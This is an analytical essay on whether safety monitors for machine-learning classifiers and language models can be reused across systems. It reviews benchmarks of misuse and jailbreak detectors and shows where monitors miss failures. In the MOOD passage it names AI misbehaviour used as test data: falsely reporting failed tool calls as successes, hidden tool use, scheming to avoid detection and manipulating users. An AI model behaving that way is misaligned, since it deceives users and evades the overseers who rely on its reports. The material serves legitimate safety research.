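A developer with a new classifier supplies labelled data from the new task. The software fits the uncertainty measures to these data and loads an adjudicator already trained on the errors of other classifiers. Unlike SINTEF's SPARDACUS detector, this adjudicator does not have to be trained on the new classifier's own errors, but the developer still needs some of those errors to measure the detection rate.

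The best result was for logistic regression, a simple classifier, on a set of network attacks called SDN20. The classifier was wrong on 22.63 per cent of the records. SPROUT rejected 22.64 per cent and left no errors, so it rejected only about one record in 10,000 unnecessarily.

Much of this success probably comes from checking a weak classifier against stronger ones. In the adjudicator for labelled tables, measures that compare the classifier's prediction with those of other classifiers account for 87 per cent of the importance. The checkers include random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which Khokhar and colleagues call the standard choice for such data. If a checker is much better than the classifier it checks, the developer could use the checker instead.

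The results for images varied more. On photographs of food, SPROUT caught 80 per cent of the errors made by AlexNet, an older image network, reducing undetected errors from 16.7 to 3.3 per cent of all outputs. It caught nearly all the errors on CIFAR-10 while rejecting fairly few outputs, but only a small share of the errors on pictures of flowers and facial expressions.

It also did less well with TabNet, a neural network for tables, on another set of network attacks. It rejected about as many predictions as TabNet got wrong, but missed many of the errors. This means it rejected about one correct prediction for every error it missed.

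Khokhar and colleagues' results show that a ready-made adjudicator can work, but not how many more errors one trained on the target dataset would have caught, because they did not compare the two.

The checkers also take time, and SPROUT made classification four to five times slower. If a pedestrian network needs 10 milliseconds per frame, a fivefold slowdown raises that to 50 milliseconds, but a camera running at 30 frames a second allows only 33. A developer can leave out the slow measures, but for images, one of the slowest is the comparison with several other networks, which accounts for almost half of the importance in the adjudicator.

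### A guarantee for any constraint

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, aim for a probabilistic guarantee that holds in any domain. The user writes a constraint, such as "do not hit a pedestrian", and sets a limit r on the probability of violating it. The framework chooses the action u that

minimises J(u), subject to P(u violates the constraint | o) ≤ r

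Here J(u) measures how poorly the action u serves the system's ordinary goal, and o is the output of a safety classifier, a model trained to predict whether the situation is dangerous. If no ordinary action meets the limit, the system takes a default action chosen by the user.

To estimate the probability, the framework uses "internal test data", which are examples labelled with the true state of the world. It counts how often the safety classifier gives each output in each state, then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pedestrian is in the car's path in 1 per cent of frames. The safety classifier reports a clear path in 2 per cent of those frames and in 95 per cent of the others. Then

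P(pedestrian | "clear") = (0.02 × 0.01) / (0.02 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0002

If r is 0.001, the car may drive on.

The safety classifier is also trained on these data, so it may do better on them than on new frames. Kim and colleagues correct for this by counting frames in a way that raises the estimate. In the numerator, they count a frame with a pedestrian as "clear" if any output within a distance ξ of the actual one would mean "clear". In the denominator, they count a frame as "clear" only if every output within that distance would mean "clear". If this raises the 2 per cent in the numerator to 3 per cent, and lowers the 2 and 95 per cent in the denominator to 1 and 90 per cent, the estimate rises from 0.0002 to 0.0003.

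Kim and colleagues prove that the true rates lie between the two cautious counts if ξ is large enough and the measurements meet some technical conditions. How large ξ must be depends on how well the internal test data cover the possible inputs and how sharply the classifier's output can change. The data must also resemble the inputs the system will receive in use, so a carmaker that collects its data only in summer has no guarantee for winter.

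The user also has to supply the share of frames with a pedestrian in the path. If the user enters 1 per cent but the true share is 5 per cent, the framework calculates a cautious estimate of 0.0003 and lets the car drive on. The estimate should be about 0.0018, which is over the limit.

The three test domains had the same mathematics but little else in common:

| Domain | Constraint | Source of the safety labels | Default action |
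|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning | Stop making a product if demand is low | Past demand | Produce nothing |
| Simulated robot | Do not enter an unsafe area within 60 time steps | The simulator | Brake as hard as possible |
| Language model | Give a harmless answer | Another model that scores harm | Decline to answer |

The researchers also used a different ξ in each domain. In production planning and language generation, the share of violations stayed below the chosen limits, as the theory predicts.

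The October 2025 version reports that the simulated robot had 3 collisions in ten million actions, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 for an existing method at the same level of performance.

Such ratios are unstable when accidents are rare. A second run could plausibly produce one collision or six. Compared with 1,000 collisions, that would be a reduction by a factor of about 170 to 1,000.

The robot also had a simulator that could label any number of actions as safe or unsafe, which few real systems have. The researchers used ten million internal test examples. A carmaker can't collect comparable data on real roads because many of the examples would have to show actions that lead to a collision. For the language model, a "harmless" answer means one that the scoring model would accept, so the scoring model's mistakes carry over to the guarantee.

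Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the data needed, which grows as α^(−n), where α is the permitted error rate and n is the number of measurements. Halving α multiplies the limit by 2^n, or 1,024 for ten measurements. The amount of data actually needed may be much lower, but for a camera image with thousands of pixels the limit is too large to be useful.

### Images, patient records and text

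Johnsen and colleagues (2025) applied the same procedure to a neural network that reads handwritten digits, a collection of decision trees that predicts heart disease, and a text classifier. A detector flags predictions that may be wrong, software produces extra information about them, and a person decides whether to trust each flagged prediction.

The method for choosing the detector's threshold is also the same for every system. The developer takes labelled examples that the classifier did not see in training and chooses the threshold with the highest Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) on them. Each classifier needs new examples and a new threshold, and may also need a different detector. SPARDACUS uses the layers of a neural network, so it cannot monitor a decision tree, which has none. A detector that uses only class probabilities could monitor both.

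For the digits, SPARDACUS monitored a network that classified 97 per cent of 1,000 test images correctly. The detector flagged 2.6 per cent of the images and had an MCC of 0.48. These figures imply that it caught a little under half of the roughly 30 errors, and that about half of its alarms were correct.

The extra information is the clearest example of a general idea that needs case-specific knowledge. For a flagged digit, the software retrieves similar images that the network previously misread in the same way. In one example, where the network had read a 9 as a 5, the software found five other images that it had wrongly read as a 5. Here, images are similar if they produced nearby values in the network's last hidden layer. Johnsen and colleagues note that the definition of similarity depends on the case.

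For the patient records, which describe 918 people by 11 features such as age and blood pressure, they instead examined whether and how a patient was unusual. For text, they altered the input in ways that shouldn't change the right answer, then checked whether the classifier's answer changed. They acknowledge that it is hard to know which alterations are harmless. Replacing a word with a synonym is usually harmless, but removing "not" isn't, and neither rule applies to a blood-pressure reading.

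Human review suits a hospital where a doctor has time to look at a doubtful case, but it is too slow for an emergency brake, which has a fraction of a second to act. The carmaker could use SINTEF's detector but would need another response to its alarms.

### Which parts carry over

The same division appears in all three systems, except that SPROUT also reuses a fitted decision rule.

| Part | SPROUT | Domain-agnostic framework | SINTEF framework |
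|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Shared for each type of data | Shared | Shared |
| Data | New labelled examples | New internal test data | New labelled examples |
| Threshold | Built into the reused adjudicator | Set by the user | Recalculated for each classifier |
| Definition of harm | All errors count equally | Written by the user as a constraint | All errors count equally |
| Fallback | Left to the surrounding system | Chosen by the user | Human review |

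Metrics are easy to reuse across systems because they are only formulas. But a developer who uses a shared metric to set a threshold also accepts its assumption about how harmful a missed error is relative to a false alarm. Suppose a monitor examines 1,000 frames, 20 of which contain errors, and the developer has to choose between two thresholds. The last two columns give the total harm at each threshold if a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed error counts as 5 or 100.

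| Threshold | Errors caught | False alarms | MCC | Harm, ratio of 5 | Harm, ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 5 | 0.57 | 55 | 1,005 |
| Low | 18 | 100 | 0.35 | 110 | 300 |

The MCC is higher at the high threshold in both cases. That threshold is the right choice when a missed error is 5 times as bad as a false alarm, but the low threshold is better once the ratio exceeds about 12. The ratio is probably well above 12 for a missed pedestrian and well below it for a misread parking sign.

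SPROUT shows that a developer can reuse a fitted decision rule, including its threshold, without changing it. But the reused rule doesn't account for the consequences of a false alarm in the new system. A sign reader that gets another look at the sign in the next frame can tolerate more rejections than a brake that stops the car at every alarm. Khokhar and colleagues accept that the response to a rejection depends on the domain and the system, and point out that an aircraft, unlike a train, cannot simply stop.

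Even a simple check may need adjusting for each system. One of the nine arrangements in Khokhar and colleagues' 2025 paper is a watchdog timer, which rejects an answer that arrives unusually early or late. The code works with any classifier, but engineers have to adjust its time limits when they change the hardware, because the normal running time changes.

*MAGS* (2026) describes a related system that uses formal proof to check the outputs of AI agents before they are used. Its translation, proof and repair steps stay the same across domains, but each domain has its own logical description. For robots, that description covers movement, spatial limits and collisions. Every robot output that the system verified also passed an independent safety check, because the description already included the properties the check measured. The system would not have guarded against a hazard missing from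 the description.

### Does reuse refute the no-free-lunch argument?

These results don't contradict the theorem. SPROUT's adjudicator depends on the assumption that errors in a new task come with the same signs of doubt and disagreement as errors in the tasks it learned from. Some possible tasks must violate this assumption, including realistic ones. Suppose the carmaker trains its pedestrian network and all the checkers on the same summer pictures. If they all miss a person in a winter coat, they agree, and the measures that most influence the adjudicator provide little evidence for rejecting the answer.

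The 2025 paper on fail-controlled classifiers measures double fault, the share of inputs that all the classifiers get wrong. The carmaker could measure this on winter pictures, but only if someone first thought to collect them.

The results count against the stronger conclusion that engineers must design a new monitor for every ML component. SPROUT's adjudicators caught errors on datasets they had not learned from, and Kim and colleagues used the same optimisation procedure for a robot and a production plan. The argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that each system needs its own data, its own balance between missed errors and false alarms, its own definition of harm and its own fallback, and that engineers have to test the finished monitor on that system.

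On this version, the domain-agnostic framework is closer to a reusable procedure for building safety cages than to a rival to them. The user must first write down a hazard as a constraint, whereas the general-purpose monitors that the argument attacks use no information about the hazards. The theorem therefore gives no reason to reject the framework. SPROUT is general-purpose in the sense that the argument attacks, but it only detects errors, so engineers have to connect it to a suitable response before it can protect anyone.

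The parts of a monitor left to each team may need little code, but they probably still need considerable expert time. For example, shared software could have supplied the second network in Vardal's speed-sign monitor and the code to train it. Someone would still have had to decide that a classifier accuracy of 60 per cent calls for a lower top speed, and that 30 per cent calls for handing over control or stopping.

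## Are language models better guarded by general or specialised monitors?

SPROUT and SINTEF's detectors monitor classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. A chatbot has no such list and no fixed task, so it may write a recipe for one user and a computer program for the next. No operational design domain (ODD) defines which requests it is meant to handle. Often there is no single right answer to compare with its output, so monitors for language models usually look for harm instead, such as a request for help with a crime or an answer that provides it. The detection rate is then the share of harmful texts the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts it flags.

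Language models are the hardest test of the no-free-lunch argument. Engineers can't list in advance everything that could go wrong with a system that accepts any text, so a safety cage for a chatbot will miss some failures. The monitor can also be a language model. Because it has learned from a vast range of text, it may correctly classify kinds of harmful requests that its developers never considered.

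Researchers first tried methods designed for smaller networks. Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs*, tested eight of them on eight language models. Each method's strengths and weaknesses varied with the task and the model, much as they had for image classifiers. More recent studies compare monitors trained specifically to detect harm with general-purpose language models given a short instruction to do the same.

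A monitor can be "specialised" in two ways. A bank that offers its customers a chatbot could buy a monitor trained on a narrow set of harms, such as known tricks for getting past a model's safety training. Or it could build a monitor from its own hazards, such as the chatbot recommending a particular share when the bank has no licence to give investment advice. Only the monitor built from the bank's hazards is a safety cage, but nearly all published comparisons are of narrowly trained monitors.

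### The BELLS benchmark

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) presents BELLS, a benchmark that sorts prompts by how harmful the request is (harmless, borderline or harmful) and by whether the user makes it directly or disguises it in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. The benchmark has 990 direct prompts, a third at each level of harm, and more than 5,000 disguised ones. The harmful prompts cover 11 categories, including fraud, hacking and invasion of privacy.

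The researchers tested five specialised products and six general models. They gave the general models a short instruction to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was harmless. One of the specialised products, NVIDIA's NeMo, is itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with a much more elaborate instruction.

The BELLS score combines the detection rates for direct and disguised prompts with the false alarm rate on harmless direct prompts:

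score = ¼ × direct detection rate + ¼ × disguised detection rate + ½ × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor that raises alarms at random scores 0.5, however often it does so.

| Monitor | Type | Detection rate, direct | Detection rate, disguised | False alarm rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | General | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
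| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | General | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
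| LangKit | Specialised | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The paper prints the headings of the two detection columns the other way round. That must be a mistake, because its separate results for direct prompts average 66.5 per cent for Lakera Guard and almost zero for LLM Guard.

Every general model scored higher than every specialised product. GPT-4's lead over the products is clear, but the margins of error for Mistral Large, NeMo and Lakera Guard overlap. LLM Guard caught four fifths of the disguised requests but almost none of the direct ones. It also missed requests disguised by a simple re-encoding of the text.

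### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton called it "the bitter lesson" of AI history that general methods using more computing power eventually outperform methods built on human expertise. Mariaccia and colleagues see the same pattern in misuse detection. They argue that the specialised products learned the surface features of known jailbreaks, while a capable general model can classify a request by its meaning. In a blog post also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, they report that some products flagged any question in a jailbreak template, even one asking for a hot chocolate recipe. They recommend building monitors from strong general models.

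The result depends partly on what the benchmark tested. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are designed to detect jailbreaks, so their failure on direct requests shows that they are narrow rather than bad at detecting jailbreaks. The researchers reply that a real filter must handle the whole range of threats. Their score also helps the jailbreak detectors by leaving out harmless requests in disguise, such as the one for hot chocolate. GPT-4 may have had an advantage too, since the researchers used it to produce the first labels for the prompts.

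Harmful requests for expert advice were an exception to this lesson. Lakera Guard flagged 43 per cent of them and Meta's Llama Guard 4, which the researchers tested only on direct prompts, flagged 47 per cent, while no general model flagged more than 30 per cent. The category has about 30 prompts, so the gap is only four or five prompts. But general models could plausibly do badly here, because whether expert advice is harmful depends largely on who is giving it and to whom.

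A general model can be useful even for monitoring itself. Mariaccia and colleagues asked models to classify prompts and, separately, to answer them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two responses conflicted on about 30 per cent of prompts and Mistral Large's on more than half, often because the model answered a request it had classified as harmful. A commenter on the blog post objected that having a model check itself roughly doubles the cost of running it, which matters when the check applies to every message.

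### A second test with newer models

Mariaccia and colleagues ran most of these tests in January and February 2025, and both kinds of monitor have improved since. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and concluded that the bitter lesson needs refining. The better type of monitor varied by task. The table gives a leading monitor of each type for three tasks.

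| Task | Monitor | Type | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag harmful requests | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Flag harmful answers | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| | GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Flag jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% |

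On direct requests and on answers, the differences between the best specialised and general monitors were not statistically significant, but the specialised ones were typically about five times faster. The false alarm rates were measured on only 300 harmless examples, so the true rates could be higher. A monitor with a true rate of 1 per cent would produce no false alarms on 300 examples about one time in twenty. If the bank's customers sent a million harmless messages a day, that monitor would flag 10,000 of them.

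On jailbreaks, the general models did better because they raised fewer false alarms. Lakera Guard caught the most jailbreaks, but it also flagged four fifths of the harmless requests that were phrased like jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues chose to label those requests harmless. As with the two carmakers, though, the correct label depends on the system. A bank that wanted to stop anyone from trying jailbreaks on its chatbot could reasonably label these requests as attacks, and many of Lakera Guard's alarms would then be correct.

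Specialised monitors were better at detecting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in text it processes, such as an email. PIGuard, a dedicated detector, caught 92.1 per cent of injections with a false alarm rate of 0.3 per cent, while general models caught at most 69.2 per cent. But Waibl and colleagues had asked the general models whether each text was harmful, and some injections are harmless, such as a hidden instruction to reply in French. They accept that a more suitable question might have narrowed the gap.

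The wording of the question also affected how well general models did on direct requests. GPT-5.2 classified 93.9 per cent of the prompts correctly with a short instruction and 86.1 per cent with a longer one that mentioned usage policies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the longer instruction, rising from 74.5 to 84.5 per cent. The benchmark used the short instruction for every model, so it probably understates how accurate Claude can be.

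Newer models mostly did not catch more misuse than older ones, which suggests that misuse detection doesn't simply follow general capability. On jailbreaks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a false alarm rate of 14.4 per cent, down from 25.6 per cent for version 4.5, but its detection rate hardly changed. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2 but also caught fewer jailbreaks. Of the 19 general and specialised monitors, 17 caught one type of disguise less than half the time.

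In an early run of the benchmark, a small Mistral model got a misleadingly high score of about 97 per cent, well ahead of the rest. The test set included prompts written by another Mistral model. After the researchers paraphrased those prompts, its score fell to 94 per cent, while the other models' scores barely changed. They think the monitor had picked up on the writing style of its own model family, which would not help it with prompts written by people.

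### Failures missing from the training data

Commercial monitors are trained on so many examples of harm that researchers can hardly tell whether a test contains anything new to them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own monitors. They define an out-of-distribution (OOD) alignment failure as unsafe behaviour by a language model in an unusual situation that its developers did not foresee. Their benchmark, MOOD, has a training set of about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and seven test sets of failures that they kept out of the training set.

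In one test set, the chatbot calls a software tool, the call fails, and the chatbot tells the user that it succeeded. In the training set, every tool call succeeds and is labelled "safe". A monitor trained on those examples tends to label the false report "safe" too.

The researchers trained a guard model, which is a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, and then added OOD detectors. One uses the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's internal activity on a new conversation and its activity on safe training conversations. The other uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the new text. The combined score is

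S = S_guard + λ × S_OOD

where λ is the largest weight that does not reduce the detection of familiar failures. The table gives detection rates for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, with the threshold set so that 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations raise an alarm.

| Failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
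| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| **Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds** | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report a rise from 39 to about 45 per cent, but their average includes the familiar failures. Without those, the guard model caught 31 per cent and the full combination caught 39 per cent. With both detectors, the monitor caught many more jailbreaks but still missed almost all the insecure code and the deception about tools. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so one false sentence in ordinary text hardly changes it.

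The extra detections can also come with far more false alarms than the 1 per cent suggests. The researchers translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a language absent from the training set. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4 per cent. If only 2 per cent of the bank's harmless conversations were unfamiliar in this way, the overall false alarm rate would rise from about 1 to 3 per cent. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data cut the rate for Swahili to 7.6 per cent. This fix needs few examples, but someone has to notice which harmless conversations the monitor is flagging, and those will differ between a bank in Nairobi and one in Oslo.

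Feng and colleagues' results also complicate the bitter lesson. Larger guard models generally did better, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model with both detectors slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter model with neither. All of their monitors are based on models first released in 2024, so the results don't show how a current frontier model would do.

To test whether broader training would solve the problem, the researchers trained six guard models, each with one additional kind of failure from the other test sets, and counted how many failures of a seventh kind at least one of them caught. Then they trained a single model on all six kinds. If breadth itself helps, the single model should catch more than the six combined. With the smallest Gemma model, it caught 70 per cent of the scheming conversations, against 36 per cent for the six, but only 8 per cent of the false reports about tools,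 against 17 per cent for the six. Broad training helped with some unfamiliar failures and made no difference, or was worse, for others.

### Learning from harmless text alone

A monitor that learned only from harmless text would need no list of harms. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested such a monitor on six language models. Their method represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. It groups safe examples with similar features into clusters, then flags a new text if its features are far from the nearest cluster's average.

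On the original test data, the simpler of their two versions had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94 on the five larger models. These scores overstate how useful it would be in practice. With Llama 3, where the AUROC was 0.94, it caught only 46 per cent of unsafe texts at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The simpler version, the more elaborate one and a standard statistical method each did best on two of the six models.

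The researchers then added harmless texts from two sources that the detector had not been trained on. Its AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, and on three of the six models it was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

Chen and colleagues corrected this by using labelled data to adjust the scores within each cluster. With labels for 1 per cent of the unsafe texts and 1 per cent of the new harmless ones, the AUROC rose above 0.96 on every model. The correction works because unsafe texts and new harmless texts tend to fall into different clusters. But the labelled examples came from the same sources as the test examples, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on harmless text from a third source. The method transferred from one model to another, but it relied on labelled examples of the kinds of text it would have to classify.

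### Monitors for one deployment

These experiments give little evidence about whether the bank should build a monitor from its own hazards. The closest recent work is *ExpGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model trained for finance, healthcare and law. Its motivating example is "haircut", which in finance means a reduction in the value a lender gives to an asset offered as security. A general monitor may take the word literally and miss a request for help with fraud. *ExpGuard* reports that its model is more robust than leading general monitors against harmful technical content and competitive with them on ordinary safety tests.

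That is evidence for training a monitor on the vocabulary of a field, but such a monitor still falls short of a safety cage. *ExpGuard* is specialised by subject, so two banks that use the same vocabulary would get the same monitor, even if only one had a licence to give investment advice.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers come closer to general monitors in method. The developer writes a "constitution", a set of rules that define harmful and harmless content. General language models then produce examples that fit the rules, and the developer trains the monitor on them. The BELLS team's blog post cites Anthropic's own results from early 2025, in which the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent, while refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. The team regards this as support for general methods. The method is general,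 but the resulting monitor depends on the rules, and a bank could in principle make a specialised one by writing rules about its own licence. Independent evidence is lacking because, as Waibl and colleagues note, outside companies cannot install Anthropic's classifiers in their own systems.

No known study makes the comparison that matters for the bank, between a monitor built around one deployment's hazards and a general model instructed to watch for the same hazards.

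The gap is most serious for agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Neither edition of BELLS tested them. Suppose the bank's chatbot can make payments and is about to send £5,000 to a new account. The wording of the payment is harmless, and whether the payment is an error depends on whether the customer authorised it. A monitor that receives only the text of the payment cannot determine this, however much other text it was trained on. Engineers have to give it the bank's records and a rule for what counts as authorisation.

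### Does broad training escape the argument?

The no-free-lunch theorem still applies to a broadly trained monitor, because the monitor relies on assumptions from its training. Its data contain many examples of what people consider harmful and how they write about it, and it works when new requests resemble those examples in ways it has learned to use. Ordinary misuse evidently does resemble them, since several monitors in BELLS-O caught about 95 per cent of harmful requests and answers with hardly any false alarms. Those results are evidence against the claim that every chatbot needs its own monitor for common harms.

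The disadvantage of a guard model is that nobody can read its assumptions. An engineer can see from the rules of Kuutti's braking cages that they ignore slippery roads, but Feng and colleagues had to test their guard model on insecure code to find out that it missed such code.

A general model is also easier to specialise. The two banks could use the same model and add a sentence about investment advice to one bank's instructions. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's terms, the instructions let the user state assumptions about the problem, so the theorem gives no reason to reject this design. The added sentence may not have the intended effect, however. When Waibl and colleagues added their full list of harm categories to the longer instruction, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 89.8 per cent but remained below its accuracy with the short instruction and no list. The bank would have to test its version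 on its own customers' requests.

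## What does the argument change in safety engineering?

Before a carmaker releases an emergency brake, it has to show that the brake is safe enough. Engineers do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The no-free-lunch argument implies that engineers can reuse the outline of the part about the monitor in later safety cases, but have to collect new evidence for each one.

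### What a safety case has to state about a monitor

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. Their templates consist of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the brake is acceptably safe on country roads". Evidence is a fact, such as a test result. An argument is the reason why the evidence, or narrower claims, support the claim. Nobody can test "acceptably safe" directly, so engineers divide that claim into narrower claims until they reach ones they can test.

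For a monitored component, the template has three narrower claims: the component performs as required, the monitor detects when the component leaves its permitted region of operation, and the recovery action brings the system back to safety. A "side claim" then has to justify that these three together are enough. This is the hardest part, because separate measurements of a component and its monitor are not enough to work out how often the component fails and the monitor misses it, as Popov and Strigini's equations show.

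The claim that a monitor works is therefore too vague to support a safety case. A usable claim specifies which failures the monitor covers, under what conditions, and at what detection and false alarm rates, as well as what the fallback is and how much risk remains.

### Where the cage enters SMIRK's safety case

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its design, its data and a complete safety case for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022).

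SMIRK's radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a safety cage checks the detection before the car brakes. The cage's main component is an autoencoder, which rejects the detection if it reproduces the part of the image showing the detected pedestrian too poorly. The cage also applies simple rules, for example that pedestrians must be on the ground.

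An alarm from this cage prevents braking, whereas an alarm from many other monitors would slow the car. In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian. Missing a pedestrian is more severe, but the driver can still brake. The driver has no chance to counteract ghost braking, so the researchers built the cage to prevent it. The cage runs only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so it cannot catch a pedestrian the network missed.

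The main requirement in the safety case is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The case splits this into two requirements for the learned component, which must recognise pedestrians and must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. The cage is the evidence for the second. It also appears in the deployment part of the case, where Borg and colleagues argue that SMIRK responds acceptably to erroneous inputs because it leaves the driver in control instead of braking.

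That response is acceptable only because there is a driver. In a driverless car, nobody would be there to brake if the cage wrongly rejected a detection, so engineers could not reuse this part of the safety case, even if the network, the cage and the roads were the same.

### What SMIRK's tests found

The simulated world contained eight kinds of pedestrian and five geometric shapes standing in for other objects. The researchers trained the network and the autoencoder on pictures of three adults in casual or business clothes. They held back two other adults for internal tests, and a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for the final verification. A separate team led that verification. The table shows the number of images with each kind of mistake, for objects within 80 metres.

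| Test | False detections without the cage | False detections with the cage | Missed pedestrians without the cage | Missed pedestrians with the cage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Verification | 330 | 23 | 210 | 2,972 |

As its designers intended, the cage rejected every shape that the network had misclassified as a pedestrian. The remaining false detections were real pedestrians whom the network had outlined badly, so braking for them would have been right. SMIRK's requirements allow one false detection per thousand images. The network alone exceeded this limit in both tests, but with the cage it stayed well within it.

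The cage rejected about 0.02 per cent of correct detections in the internal test and 1.8 per cent in the verification, roughly 90 times the rate. The network and the cage were the same in both tests, but the pictures showed different people and shapes. The published breakdown shows that 2,546 of the 2,762 wrongly rejected detections in the verification were of the construction worker. The network had detected him correctly, but the cage probably rejected these detections because nobody in the training data wore similar clothes.

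In all of these rejections, the pedestrian was less than 50 metres away. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers 50 metres in 2.6 seconds.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but one result contradicts this. The requirement is that at most 1 per cent of five-image sequences have two or more images in which the system misses a pedestrian, but the table of results uses a limit of 3 per cent. In the verification, the figure was 0.13 per cent without the cage and 2.3 per cent with it. The figure with the cage meets the limit in the table but not the requirement.

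Whether the cage makes the car safer depends on what the car meets on the road. In the verification, the network alone mistook about 5 per cent of the images of shapes for pedestrians, and the cage prevented all of these mistakes. If a ghost detection and a rejected pedestrian did equal harm, the cage would be worth having only if the car met at least one object like these shapes for every three pedestrians. The safety case has no estimate of this ratio.

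The researchers also tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, then repeated them with small random changes. In the original 25, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time, including in four encounters with the construction worker, and avoided all but two collisions. It never braked for a shape in either round. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because if the encounters were random draws, a system that braked for one shape in ten would still pass all 26 tests with shapes about one time in fifteen.

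Borg and colleagues' evidence supports a fairly precise claim about the cage:

| Part of the claim | SMIRK's cage |
|---|---|
| Failures covered | Objects mistaken for pedestrians, but not missed pedestrians |
| Conditions | Clear daylight, an empty rural road, at most 70 km/h, one object at least 10 metres away |
| Measured rates in the verification | 93% of false detections rejected, 1.8% of correct detections rejected |
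| Fallback | No automatic braking, with the driver in control |
| Remaining risk | Missed pedestrians on 3.2% of images within 50 metres, with no estimate of how many accidents this would cause |

The lower limit is 10 metres because the autoencoder could not reliably tell pedestrians from cylinders at close range. The researchers switched it off for nearer objects, so for those the car relies on the network without this check.

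### Reasons to doubt a monitor

Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, the figure of 2.3 per cent is a rebutting defeater for the claim that SMIRK meets all its requirements. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. Engineers add defeaters to the safety case and answer them with new evidence, a narrower claim or a change to the design.

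The researchers collected defeaters for monitors partly through workshops with outside experts. Several apply to SMIRK:

| Reason for doubt | How it applies to SMIRK | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| An oversensitive monitor makes the wider system less safe | The cage stops the car braking for some construction workers | Add more kinds of clothing to the training data and test the effect on collisions |
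| The component and the monitor find the same situations difficult | Both use the same camera image and learned from the same three people | Check detections with a different sensor |
| Testing does not cover the whole region of operation | The only false pedestrians were geometric shapes | Test with animals, signs and roadside objects |
| The simulated environment is not realistic enough | All the shapes had the same simplified radar signature | Ask a radar expert to review the simulation, and test on a track |
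| Nobody has checked how people take over | The driver is the fallback, but the tests did not include one | Test with drivers in a simulator |

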